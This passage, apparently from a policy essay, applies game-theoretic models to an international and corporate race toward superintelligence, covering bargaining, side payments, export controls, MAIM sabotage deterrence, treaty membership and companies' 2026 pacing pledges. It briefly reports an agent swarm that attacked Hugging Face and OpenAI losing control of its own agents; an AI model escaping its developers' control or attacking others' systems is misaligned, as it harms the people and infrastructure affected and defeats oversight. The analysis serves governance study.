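Suppose the leader makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how well the follower would do in a race. A weak follower expects a race to give it 0.4 of the control and will accept a deal worth 0.76. A strong one expects 0.6 and will accept no less than 1.24. If the leader offers 1.24, either type will accept, and the leader keeps 3.76 of the 5.0 that a joint pause is worth to the two of them. If it offers 0.76, it keeps 4.24 when the follower is weak, but when the follower is strong it ends up in a race that is worth only 0.76 to it. The low offer is better for the leader if it thinks the chance of a strong follower is below about 14 percent, so a rational leader may knowingly risk a race.

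The follower can't solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak follower would say the same. Proving its strength may also make it weaker. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't have convinced the Russians without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. A state with a secret training method faces a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration might help its rival copy the method.

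But more information doesn't always bring a deal closer. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that theories based on private information imply that states would always settle if they knew everything about each other. But in 1939, as Britain became more confident about what Hitler wanted, it also became surer that it would not concede it.

### Promises that later power undoes

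A state that expects to grow weaker may fight now to avoid having to accept a worse peace later. Its rising rival would like to promise to keep its demands moderate, so as not to be attacked while it is still weak, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. In Fearon's model, this commitment problem can lead to war even though both sides know exactly how strong they are and what the other wants.

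With AI, both the leader and the follower face this problem. If the race continues, the leader may soon be too strong to resist, which gives the follower a reason to sabotage the leader now. If both pause, the time the follower would need for a breakout shrinks every month as computing power grows (see the section on verification), so the leader may prefer to race while it is still well ahead.

Powell gives a condition for when such a shift defeats every possible deal. Take the payoff that each side can secure for itself by fighting or, in this case, by racing. Leaving out discounting, bargaining fails if

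(rising side's racing payoff later − its racing payoff now) > (value of a deal to both − both sides' racing payoffs now).

The right-hand side is the 3.0 that the two countries gain by pausing. In Gan's example, no shift in power is large enough to exceed it. Even if the follower's expected share of control in a race rose from 0.4 to 1, its racing payoff would rise by only 1.44. But if both governments see no danger in AI, a pause saves them only the cost of development, and the right-hand side falls to 1.2. No deal could then save a pause that moved more than 30 percentage points of control to the follower, because the follower couldn't credibly promise the leader enough in return. So when both governments fear a disaster, they have more to gain from a deal and can tolerate a larger shift in power.

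A deal is also harder to reach when fighting would destroy less. In Powell's simplest model, with patient states, a war that destroys 20 percent of the stakes becomes unavoidable if one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the alternative to a deal is instead a cyberattack on data centres that destroys only 5 percent, a rise of just over five points makes the attack unavoidable.

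Some concessions shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it didn't trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries went to war. Powell finds that such bargaining can succeed when each concession changes the balance only a little, but may fail when one changes it a lot. By that logic, selling chips to a follower in small batches would be safer for a leader than handing over the weights of its best model.

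A rising state can also make its promise believable by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. Plan A's kill switches for new chips work on the same principle.

A leader may also grow unwilling to keep paying for its safety. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Neither happened, but a leader that had to pay for inspectors with no end date would have a similar reason to finish the race.

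### Prizes that can't be split, and terms that last

Powell argues that two sides can draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, and superintelligence may be impossible to divide if it gives one country total control. In Gan's example, a draw that gave the leader a 60 percent chance of full control would be worth 2.86 to the leader and 2.14 to the follower, the same as shared control. But the loser would have a strong reason to ignore the result and restart its programme, so an indivisible prize also creates a commitment problem.

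Fearon's 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* argued that when two sides expect a long future together, a deal is easier to enforce, because a cheater loses more years of cooperation, but harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose that getting its preferred terms is worth one unit a year to a government, and that each side loses half a unit for every month of delay. The government would then accept up to six months of delay to get its preferred terms on a three-year pause, and up to 30 months on a 15-year pause. A short first agreement would be quicker to negotiate, but the threat of ending it would deter cheating less.

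### Paying the follower

If the leader paid the follower 0.12, or 3 percent of the value of strategic control, each would gain 1.5 from a pause. Gan doesn't include side payments, so the figures in this part extend his formula and are not his results. They assume that a unit of payoff is worth the same to both sides.

The payment's effect on the critical window (the shortest response window that can support an agreement) depends on what happens to the payment if the follower cheats.

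| Terms of the payment | Follower's critical window (months) | Agreement can last until about month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No payment | 11.15 | 3 |
| The follower keeps it whatever happens | 10.3 | 6 |
| The follower loses it if inspectors catch a breach in time | 9.6 | 8 |
| The follower loses it after any breach | 8.8 | 11 |

A payment that the follower keeps whatever happens makes it more willing to sign but no less tempted to cheat. If the follower loses the payment after any breach, it is less tempted to cheat, and the two sides need fewer inspections. At the start of the pause, each side's monitoring cost falls from 1.28 to 1.09. The leader saves more on monitoring than it pays the follower, so its net gain rises from 0.34 to 0.41, while the follower's rises from 0.10 to 0.41.

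Larger payments deter the follower more, but they also give the leader a reason to cheat so that it can stop paying. A payment of 0.3 lowers the follower's critical window to 7.6 months and raises the leader's from 3.7 to 8.1 months. Above about 0.45, the leader's critical window exceeds the 12 months that the example allows.

Terms that punish every breach are hard to arrange because a breach may stay secret for a long time. The leader could withhold the money until the pause ends, when it would know whether the follower had broken out. But then the follower would have to trust the leader to pay once the leader no longer needed its cooperation.

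### Sharing technology to end a race

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes that the leader compensate the follower with technology instead. In the model, two states make AI discoveries at random. Each discovery is immediately useful, especially if only one state has it, and may be the breakthrough to "transformative AI". The breakthrough ends the race, with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the loser. Research also causes accidents that harm both states.

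Under the bargain, the follower stops all research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the follower does any research, the bargain ends and the race resumes.

Cash often fails where this works. A follower that accepts cash and stops its research falls further and further behind, until the leader can safely stop paying. The follower can see this coming, so it would return to the race before that point. The leader can see that too, and would stop paying earlier still, and by this reasoning the deal falls apart before it begins. A single large payment is no better, because the follower could take it and go on racing. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten a return, which gives the leader a reason to keep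 its side of the deal. (For other values in the model, only cash works.)

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is three or more, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win anyway. If the loser's penalty falls from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader isn't worried enough about losing to share anything. A distant follower drops out without any deal when ordinary discoveries are worth little, but if they are worth a great deal, no gap of any size prevents a race.

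#### Doing without verification

The bargain can hold even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing research. Secret research costs money and may cause an accident that reveals it, while an honest follower receives the leader's discoveries for free. The follower therefore gains nothing by cheating if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging enough.

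If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead hand one over at fixed intervals. This also works for some values of the model's parameters, but bad luck can end it, because a leader that has found nothing new may have nothing left to share, and the follower can't tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager test each kind of secrecy separately, so they don't show that the bargain would hold if neither side could see what the other was doing.

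Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. According to an American estimate from 1958, several of these states could have built a bomb within a decade, and they objected to a draft of the treaty that offered them too little in return. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. However, Stafford and Trager also cite studies which found that civilian assistance made states more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also came with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it isn't evidence that such a bargain can work without verification.

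#### Is there time for it?

The follower gives up the breakthrough in exchange for years of smaller benefits, so the deal is most attractive when the breakthrough is a long way off. In the example with the two-discovery gap, the breakthrough is 25 periods away on average. If Kokotajlo is right that AI will probably do all AI research by the end of 2028, a follower would have little time to enjoy those benefits.

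The bargain also lets the leader keep developing AI rather than pause, with less pressure to cut corners because no one is competing with it. In this model, transformative AI is good for the winner, so the deal doesn't address the danger that the winner loses control of it.

### What the leader could offer

| Offer | Can the leader withdraw it after a breach? | Would it help the follower break out? |
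| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Only future deliveries | Yes |
| Rented computing, or use of finished models | Yes, at once | Only if the leader fails to notice misuse |
| Money or a share of profits | Yes, unless it has already paid | Somewhat, since money can buy chips and staff |
| Joint safety research | Not what the follower has learned | Only if the research also improves capability |
| A security guarantee | Yes | No |

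By these standards, rented computing is better than chips. Stafford and Trager mention a similar option, in which the leader lets the follower use its technology without explaining how it works. The follower would then depend on a service that the leader could switch off at any time, so it might want an independent supplier.

Joint safety research also benefits the leader, so the leader has a reason to continue even if it feels no obligation to the follower.

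A security guarantee addresses the follower's fear of what the leader would do with its dominance. If the guarantee raised the follower's value of surviving without control from 1 to 1.5 in Gan's formula, the critical window would fall from 11.15 to about 8.9 months, nearly as far as with the best-designed payment. But if it raised that value above 1.8, the follower would no longer restart its programme when it caught the leader cheating, so the leader could break the pause without provoking a restart. The guarantee is also the hardest offer to believe, because the follower would need it most when the leader had become strong enough to ignore it.

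### Do export controls help the leader get a deal?

Restrictions on chip exports slow the follower, which gives the leader more time to respond to a breach. In Gan's simulation, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter increases the time it needs to catch up from 12 to 13.5 months.

The same restrictions also worsen the follower's prospects in a race. This makes a pause that preserves those prospects less valuable to the follower and a breakout more tempting. If the leader's expected share of control rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the critical window grows from 6.9 to 8.9 months, which more than cancels the extra 1.5 months. Gan varies speed and control separately, but together the two results suggest that restrictions of this strength make an agreement harder to sustain once they raise the leader's expected share by about four percentage points.

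In Stafford and Trager's model, it is the leader that loses interest in a deal as the gap widens. The follower becomes more willing to accept one, but if export controls push it from two discoveries behind to three, the leader has no reason to offer one. This result differs from Gan's because a breakout in Gan's game can give even a distant follower full control, while a distant follower in Stafford and Trager's model has little chance of ever catching up.

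The leader can bargain with its controls only if it is willing to relax them, but relaxing them too far would undermine the pause. In a rough calculation with Gan's catch-up formula, doubling the follower's computing power would shorten its catch-up time from 12 months to just over 10. The pause could still begin, because with the best-designed payment it requires a catch-up time of at least 8.8 months. Quadrupling the follower's computing power would cut the time to about 8.6 months, and the pause would fail from the start. The leader would therefore do better to ease the controls in stages, each depending on inspection results, than to lift them all on the day of signing.

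## Enforcement and the countries that stay outside

If the follower accepted eased export controls and then broke the pause, no court could make it stop. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

An agreement between great powers therefore has to be self-enforcing. Each member must do better by keeping it than by breaking it. If one breaks it anyway, the others must do better by punishing the cheater than by letting the matter drop. Otherwise the threat of punishment is not credible, and the cheater will expect to go unpunished.

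### Three answers to a breach

A country can threaten to resume the race if it catches its rival cheating. The threat is credible in the running example because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. In Gan's general condition, restarting is worthwhile if the strategic control it recovers, times the chance of surviving to enjoy it, exceeds the extra development cost plus the extra danger to everything else the country has. In the example, the gain is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the loss is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. If the country valued survival at more than 3 instead of 1, the threat would no longer be credible. So the governments most afraid of AI will find it hardest to convince a cheater that they would resume the race.

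Withholding trade or chips is less dangerous, but it also harms the country that does it. Suppose that harm is 0.2, and that if the embargo fails it is too late to restart. The embargo then beats resuming the race only if it has at least a 32 percent chance of bringing the cheater back to the pause. A chip embargo can be worthwhile even if the cheater never gives in, because stopping future deliveries slows the breakout, though it does not remove the chips already delivered. Chip makers would lobby for exemptions, so an embargo that starts automatically is more believable than one a government has to argue for at home. *Against racing to AGI* names severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but warns that because the prize is so large, penalties would have to be very strong and perhaps respond to quite small breaches.

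A country could also disable the cheater's project. Suppose sabotage restores the pause half the time, a failed attempt leads to a joint race, and a war is worth 0, the same as extinction. With Gan's payoffs, sabotage is better than resuming the race if the chance that it starts a war is below 43 percent. A government that sees no danger in AI values the pause at 2.8 and the race at 2.2, so it would choose sabotage only if that chance were below 12 percent. Both figures make sabotage look better than it is, because they assume the sabotaged country returns to the old pause as if nothing had happened.

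### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

None of these punishments is much use once the cheater has won. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares this with nuclear deterrence. A state that launches a nuclear first strike gains V if the strike disarms its enemy, suffers D in retaliation if it doesn't, and pays I either way. If π is the chance of success, the strike pays only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

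With I at 1 and D at 10, a strike with a 90 percent chance of working is worthwhile if the prize is above about 2.2, but at 10 percent the prize must be above 100. Nuclear powers keep π, the chance that a strike works, low by having weapons that would survive an attack. In the paper's model, the loser of the AI race has no equivalent deterrent because the winner dominates it in every field, so any punishment has to come before the race ends.

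In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that works this way. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM: a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. The argument has four premises:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and might even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
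2. Its rivals can't rely on a promise that it won't, and they are also in danger if it loses control of the AI.
3. They can notice such a project and disable it before it finishes, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres and fragile supply chains.
4. Disabling it is less risky for them than letting it finish.

If all four are true, states will threaten sabotage, and a state that knows this won't try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the temptation to attack comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without any doctrine. To make the situation more orderly, they want governments to tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, respond to those in graduated steps, and avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that look like a bid for dominance. Governments would add inspections later.

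Critics doubt the third premise most. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a government can count its rival's chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A government might also mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose the chance of a real bid in any year is 5 percent, and intelligence agencies detect 80 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. Only about 30 percent of alarms would be real, so a government that acted on all of them would usually attack an innocent project. Each side would know this about the other, which gives both a reason to strike first.

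Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that, on most projections, AI systems that do their own research would need months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds this last point circular, because a government that can't see whether its rival has crossed a line can't credibly threaten to punish it, and so can't use that threat to get its inspectors in.

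It is also unclear which advance in AI should trigger a response. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask which step should make China act. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to respond, and that a state could approach it so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. An earlier line would also cover ordinary products, because a model that gets better at writing software also gets better at AI research.

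Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone can tell when a power grid has failed, so only the response is uncertain. With AI, the two governments might also disagree about whether anything had happened that called for a response.

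The threat of American nuclear retaliation also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project, and might prefer to risk American dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM would work only if leaders on both sides already believed in it, but they couldn't determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

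The threat of sabotage might not deter a state even if everyone believed it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it. Gan's payoffs support this objection. If sabotage only returns both countries to the pause, a cheater gets 3.2 when it succeeds and 2.5 when it fails, so it never does worse than by complying. If the cheater also loses the extra 0.6 it put into development, its rival has to stop 54 percent of breakouts in time to deter it, compared with 32 percent when the punishment is a resumed race. MIRI concludes that a state would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which makes escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is useful even against a determined racer, because the racer must spend money on protection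 and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

MAIM looks more plausible as a way to enforce a treaty than as a replacement for one. A written limit would make clear what counts as a violation, and inspections would reduce false alarms, but the danger of escalation would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification.

The critics' remedies conflict. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, and accept a delay in some of AI's benefits. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he would have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would hide, disperse and harden American ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient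 AI industry. But inspectors would find hidden, dispersed projects much harder to count, so following Mazarr's advice would make a pause harder to verify.

### Why so few states join

When there are more than two countries, a state can also stay outside an agreement and benefit from what the members achieve. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. A simple version of his model has ten identical states. When one state holds back, all ten gain 1, but that state also loses 2.5. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 2.5 to gain 1.

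The members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Would a member leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | The treaty does nothing, since restraint would cost each member more than it gained |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | No, because the other two would give up and it would get 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | Yes, because the other three would carry on and it would get 3 |
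| 10 | 7.5 | – | Yes, because the other nine would carry on and it would get 9 |

Only three of the ten states in the model join the treaty, and the ten get a total payoff of 22.5 out of a possible 75. Members of a treaty that included all ten could threaten to abandon restraint if any state left. But the threat wouldn't be credible, because each of the remaining nine would lose 6.5 by carrying it out.

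If a state gives up 8.5 by restraining itself, instead of 2.5, nine states join, but even full cooperation then gains each state only 1.5. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

AI may not fit this pattern. In Barrett's model, each state's restraint is useful whatever the others do, but if a single racer can cause the disaster, restraint by the other nine may achieve almost nothing. Suppose that each state loses 2.5 by holding back, and gains 10 if all ten hold back but nothing if even one races. A state that leaves a complete treaty then falls from 7.5 to 0, so no punishment is needed to keep it in. But if one state refuses to join, the others would each lose 2.5 by holding back and gain nothing. The race becomes a stag hunt with ten hunters, in which each state holds back only if it is at least 86 percent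 sure that each of the others will (assuming that the states decide independently).

The value of a partial agreement depends on whether each additional racer adds danger. If every racer brings an independent 20 percent risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 11 percent with ten racers and 80 percent with one, so a treaty that stopped nine of the ten would be well worth having. If the danger comes entirely from whichever state finishes first, the same treaty may only change who causes the disaster. A state that stays outside also has more to gain than in Barrett's model, because it might win the race as well as benefit from the other states' restraint.

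Few states could compete in the AI race today, so the United States and China could start an agreement without the rest. Other countries would matter more over time, because companies could move their data centres to countries without limits.

### Making membership pay

Nearly every country takes part in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later banned imports of some products that contained them.

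Suppose that the members in Barrett's example ban trade with outsiders, and that each broken trading relationship lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.5. A state that leaves a ten-member treaty then gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, less than the 7.5 it gets by staying. The ban doesn't help a small treaty, because with three members, each would lose seven trading partners and end up with −3. Once seven states belong, no member gains by leaving and every outsider gains by joining. The Protocol avoided the losses of a small start by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

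Members had a selfish reason to enforce the ban, because without it production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and taken sales from the members' own companies. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards.

Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than limiting AI. Chemical companies could make substitutes for the refrigerants that damaged it, and the United States expected to benefit even if it acted alone. No government thought it could gain lasting power over the others by continuing to make the old refrigerants after the others stopped.

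### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues (2023) apply similar trade measures to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. The organisation would check whether a country had adopted the agreed standards and was enforcing them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which an international body audits how countries oversee their airlines. If a country falls short, others may restrict its flights.

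A country would join to keep its customers, even if it thought the danger was exaggerated. Members would also have a reason to enforce the import ban, since it protects their companies from competitors that spend less on safety. Certification therefore suits common standards and licensing.

It is harder to tell whether a product was made with AI than whether a refrigerator contains a banned gas. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. An import ban on AI services or chips would be easier to enforce than one on every product an uncertified AI helped design.

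The greater weakness is that market access matters most to companies that want customers. A government that expects superintelligence to give it strategic control may accept years of lost exports, and the proposal covers only civilian AI. Certification might therefore keep small countries from becoming havens for reckless developers but fail to stop either leading country from racing.

### What middle powers could change

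Middle powers are states such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which have money, markets or parts of the chip supply chain but don't lead the race. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they form a coalition against superintelligence and put economic pressure on countries outside it until the superpowers join.

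Gan's payoffs show how much pressure this would take. Suppose the coalition penalises any country that races, whatever its rival does. A penalty above 0.4 makes waiting better than joining a race, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Above 0.7, restraint is each leader's best choice whatever the other does, and the game becomes harmony. A penalty of 0.7 is about a sixth of what strategic control is worth in the example. If strategic control were worth twice as much, the penalty would have to triple to 2.1.

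The coalition would have Barrett's problem too, since each member would want the others to bear the cost of an embargo. It would also be most likely to break up when the penalty mattered most, because each middle power would want the leader's favour more as the leader came closer to winning.

Governments are not currently moving in this direction. Chatham House reports that middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology, and that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the European Union's requirements for the most general AI models. It also describes Pax Silica, an American-led group built around secure supply chains. Countries that join such a group to secure their own supplies would struggle to cut off the United States, though they could help it pressure China.

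*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that such countries pool their resources and build advanced AI together. This would make them less dependent on the leaders and might earn them a place in negotiations. A joint project would also add another developer, and in most of the race models that makes a disaster more likely, unless the project replaced several national ones or kept to stricter limits.

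Middle powers might do more by making an agreement easier to keep. They could supply neutral inspectors, guard stocks of chips, or host data centres where each side could check on the other. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause by 13 months. If neutral inspectors could reduce the cost that much, middle powers would help both leaders without threatening either.

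## What AI companies have asked for and done

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began asking for limits on AI, which would bind their own companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) had explained why a company might want this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company that develops AI carefully spends more money and may lose the advantage of being first. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they won't pay much extra for a safer one. Many companies may still prefer to be careful, but each has reason to do so only if it expects the others to be careful too.

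Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help companies cooperate, and all five have counterparts in the example payoffs used above for two countries. The first four are that joint restraint is worth a lot (2.5), a joint race is bad for everyone (1.0), a company loses little by holding back alone (0.4), and it gains little by racing against a restrained rival (0.7). The last is trust, and a penalty for racing makes a rival easier to trust because cheating is less rewarding.

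In 2018, Microsoft called for regulation that would require companies, including itself, to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition.

### Four reasons to want a rule

A company that asks for a rule may have less admirable reasons too, and each should show in what it asks for and does.

| Why the company wants the rule | What it would do | What would count against this reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
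| It can't afford to slow down alone | Accept a limit that costs it part of its lead, and let outsiders check | It resists the limit even when every rival is bound |
| It fears a disaster caused by a rival | Give rivals its safety methods | It keeps useful safety work secret |
| The rule costs competitors more | Ask for fixed costs that small firms must also bear | It wants small developers exempted |
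| It wants to head off a stricter rule | Ask that the rule override state laws or limit its liability | It leaves states and courts free to go further |

Gan's model of competing companies shows why the kind of rule matters. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize and a stake of 2.65. If a licensing rule costs each company 0.2 and drives one rival out, the leader's chance rises to 71 percent and its stake to 3.13. The leader therefore gains 0.28 after compliance costs, even if the rule makes nobody safer.

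If a speed limit lets both rivals draw level, the leader's stake falls to 2.0. It should then support the limit only if it thinks the limit will raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about a third, for instance from 60 to 80 percent. A leader that supports such a limit is probably afraid of a catastrophe. But if the limit leaves everyone's position unchanged, the leader gives up very little by supporting it, so its support is weaker evidence of fear.

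### Offers to slow down if others do

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

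The answers don't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A company would want a joint pause equally in either game, but it would keep to the pause in a stag hunt and break it in a prisoner's dilemma. It would have been better to ask whether the companies would still pause if nobody could catch them racing.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. By June it had made a new pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. Both moves make as much sense for a company that doesn't want to slow down at all as for one that would be hurt too much by slowing down alone. Anthropic could help outsiders tell the difference by saying which rivals count, what limit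 it would accept and who would check compliance.

Requests to governments became more frequent over the summer. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The scientists signed as individuals, so the letter did not commit any company. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

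On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

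Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also said coordination would let companies do this work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. If he is right, Anthropic would lose little from a coordinated slowdown, so his support for it is weak evidence of his motives.

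Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. His doubts may matter more than Musk's support because, without a treaty, restraint depends on the least worried company.

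China is the hardest part of the plan. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the missile treaty SALT. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering everyday questions.

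According to the article, Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead through chip controls. These aims conflict in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a large lead gives the follower a reason to race.

At Davos, Amodei said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters.

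### What companies did on their own

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward), slowed its broader development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The training pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals, but it had just lost control of its own agents and needed to fix that whatever its rivals did.

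On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, though smaller-scale research continued.

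By a rough estimate from Gan's model, a leader that gives up six weeks to such a delay loses about 3 percent of its stake, if leads shorter than a year are worth proportionally less. Amodei says that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. A leader that gave up four months would lose about 8 percent. These losses are real, but small for a company that believes the danger is as great as Amodei says.

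Outsiders can't check the delay because, as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

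The same day, Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary rule's 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that, once AI is improving itself, only six more generations of Anthropic's models would bring it to the level he worries about. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the proposed law's 60 to 90 day waits would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. Either rule would delay progress by less than these totals, because researchers could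 keep working with the previous model. So by Amodei's own reasoning, the voluntary rule is far too weak and the proposed law is at best barely strong enough.

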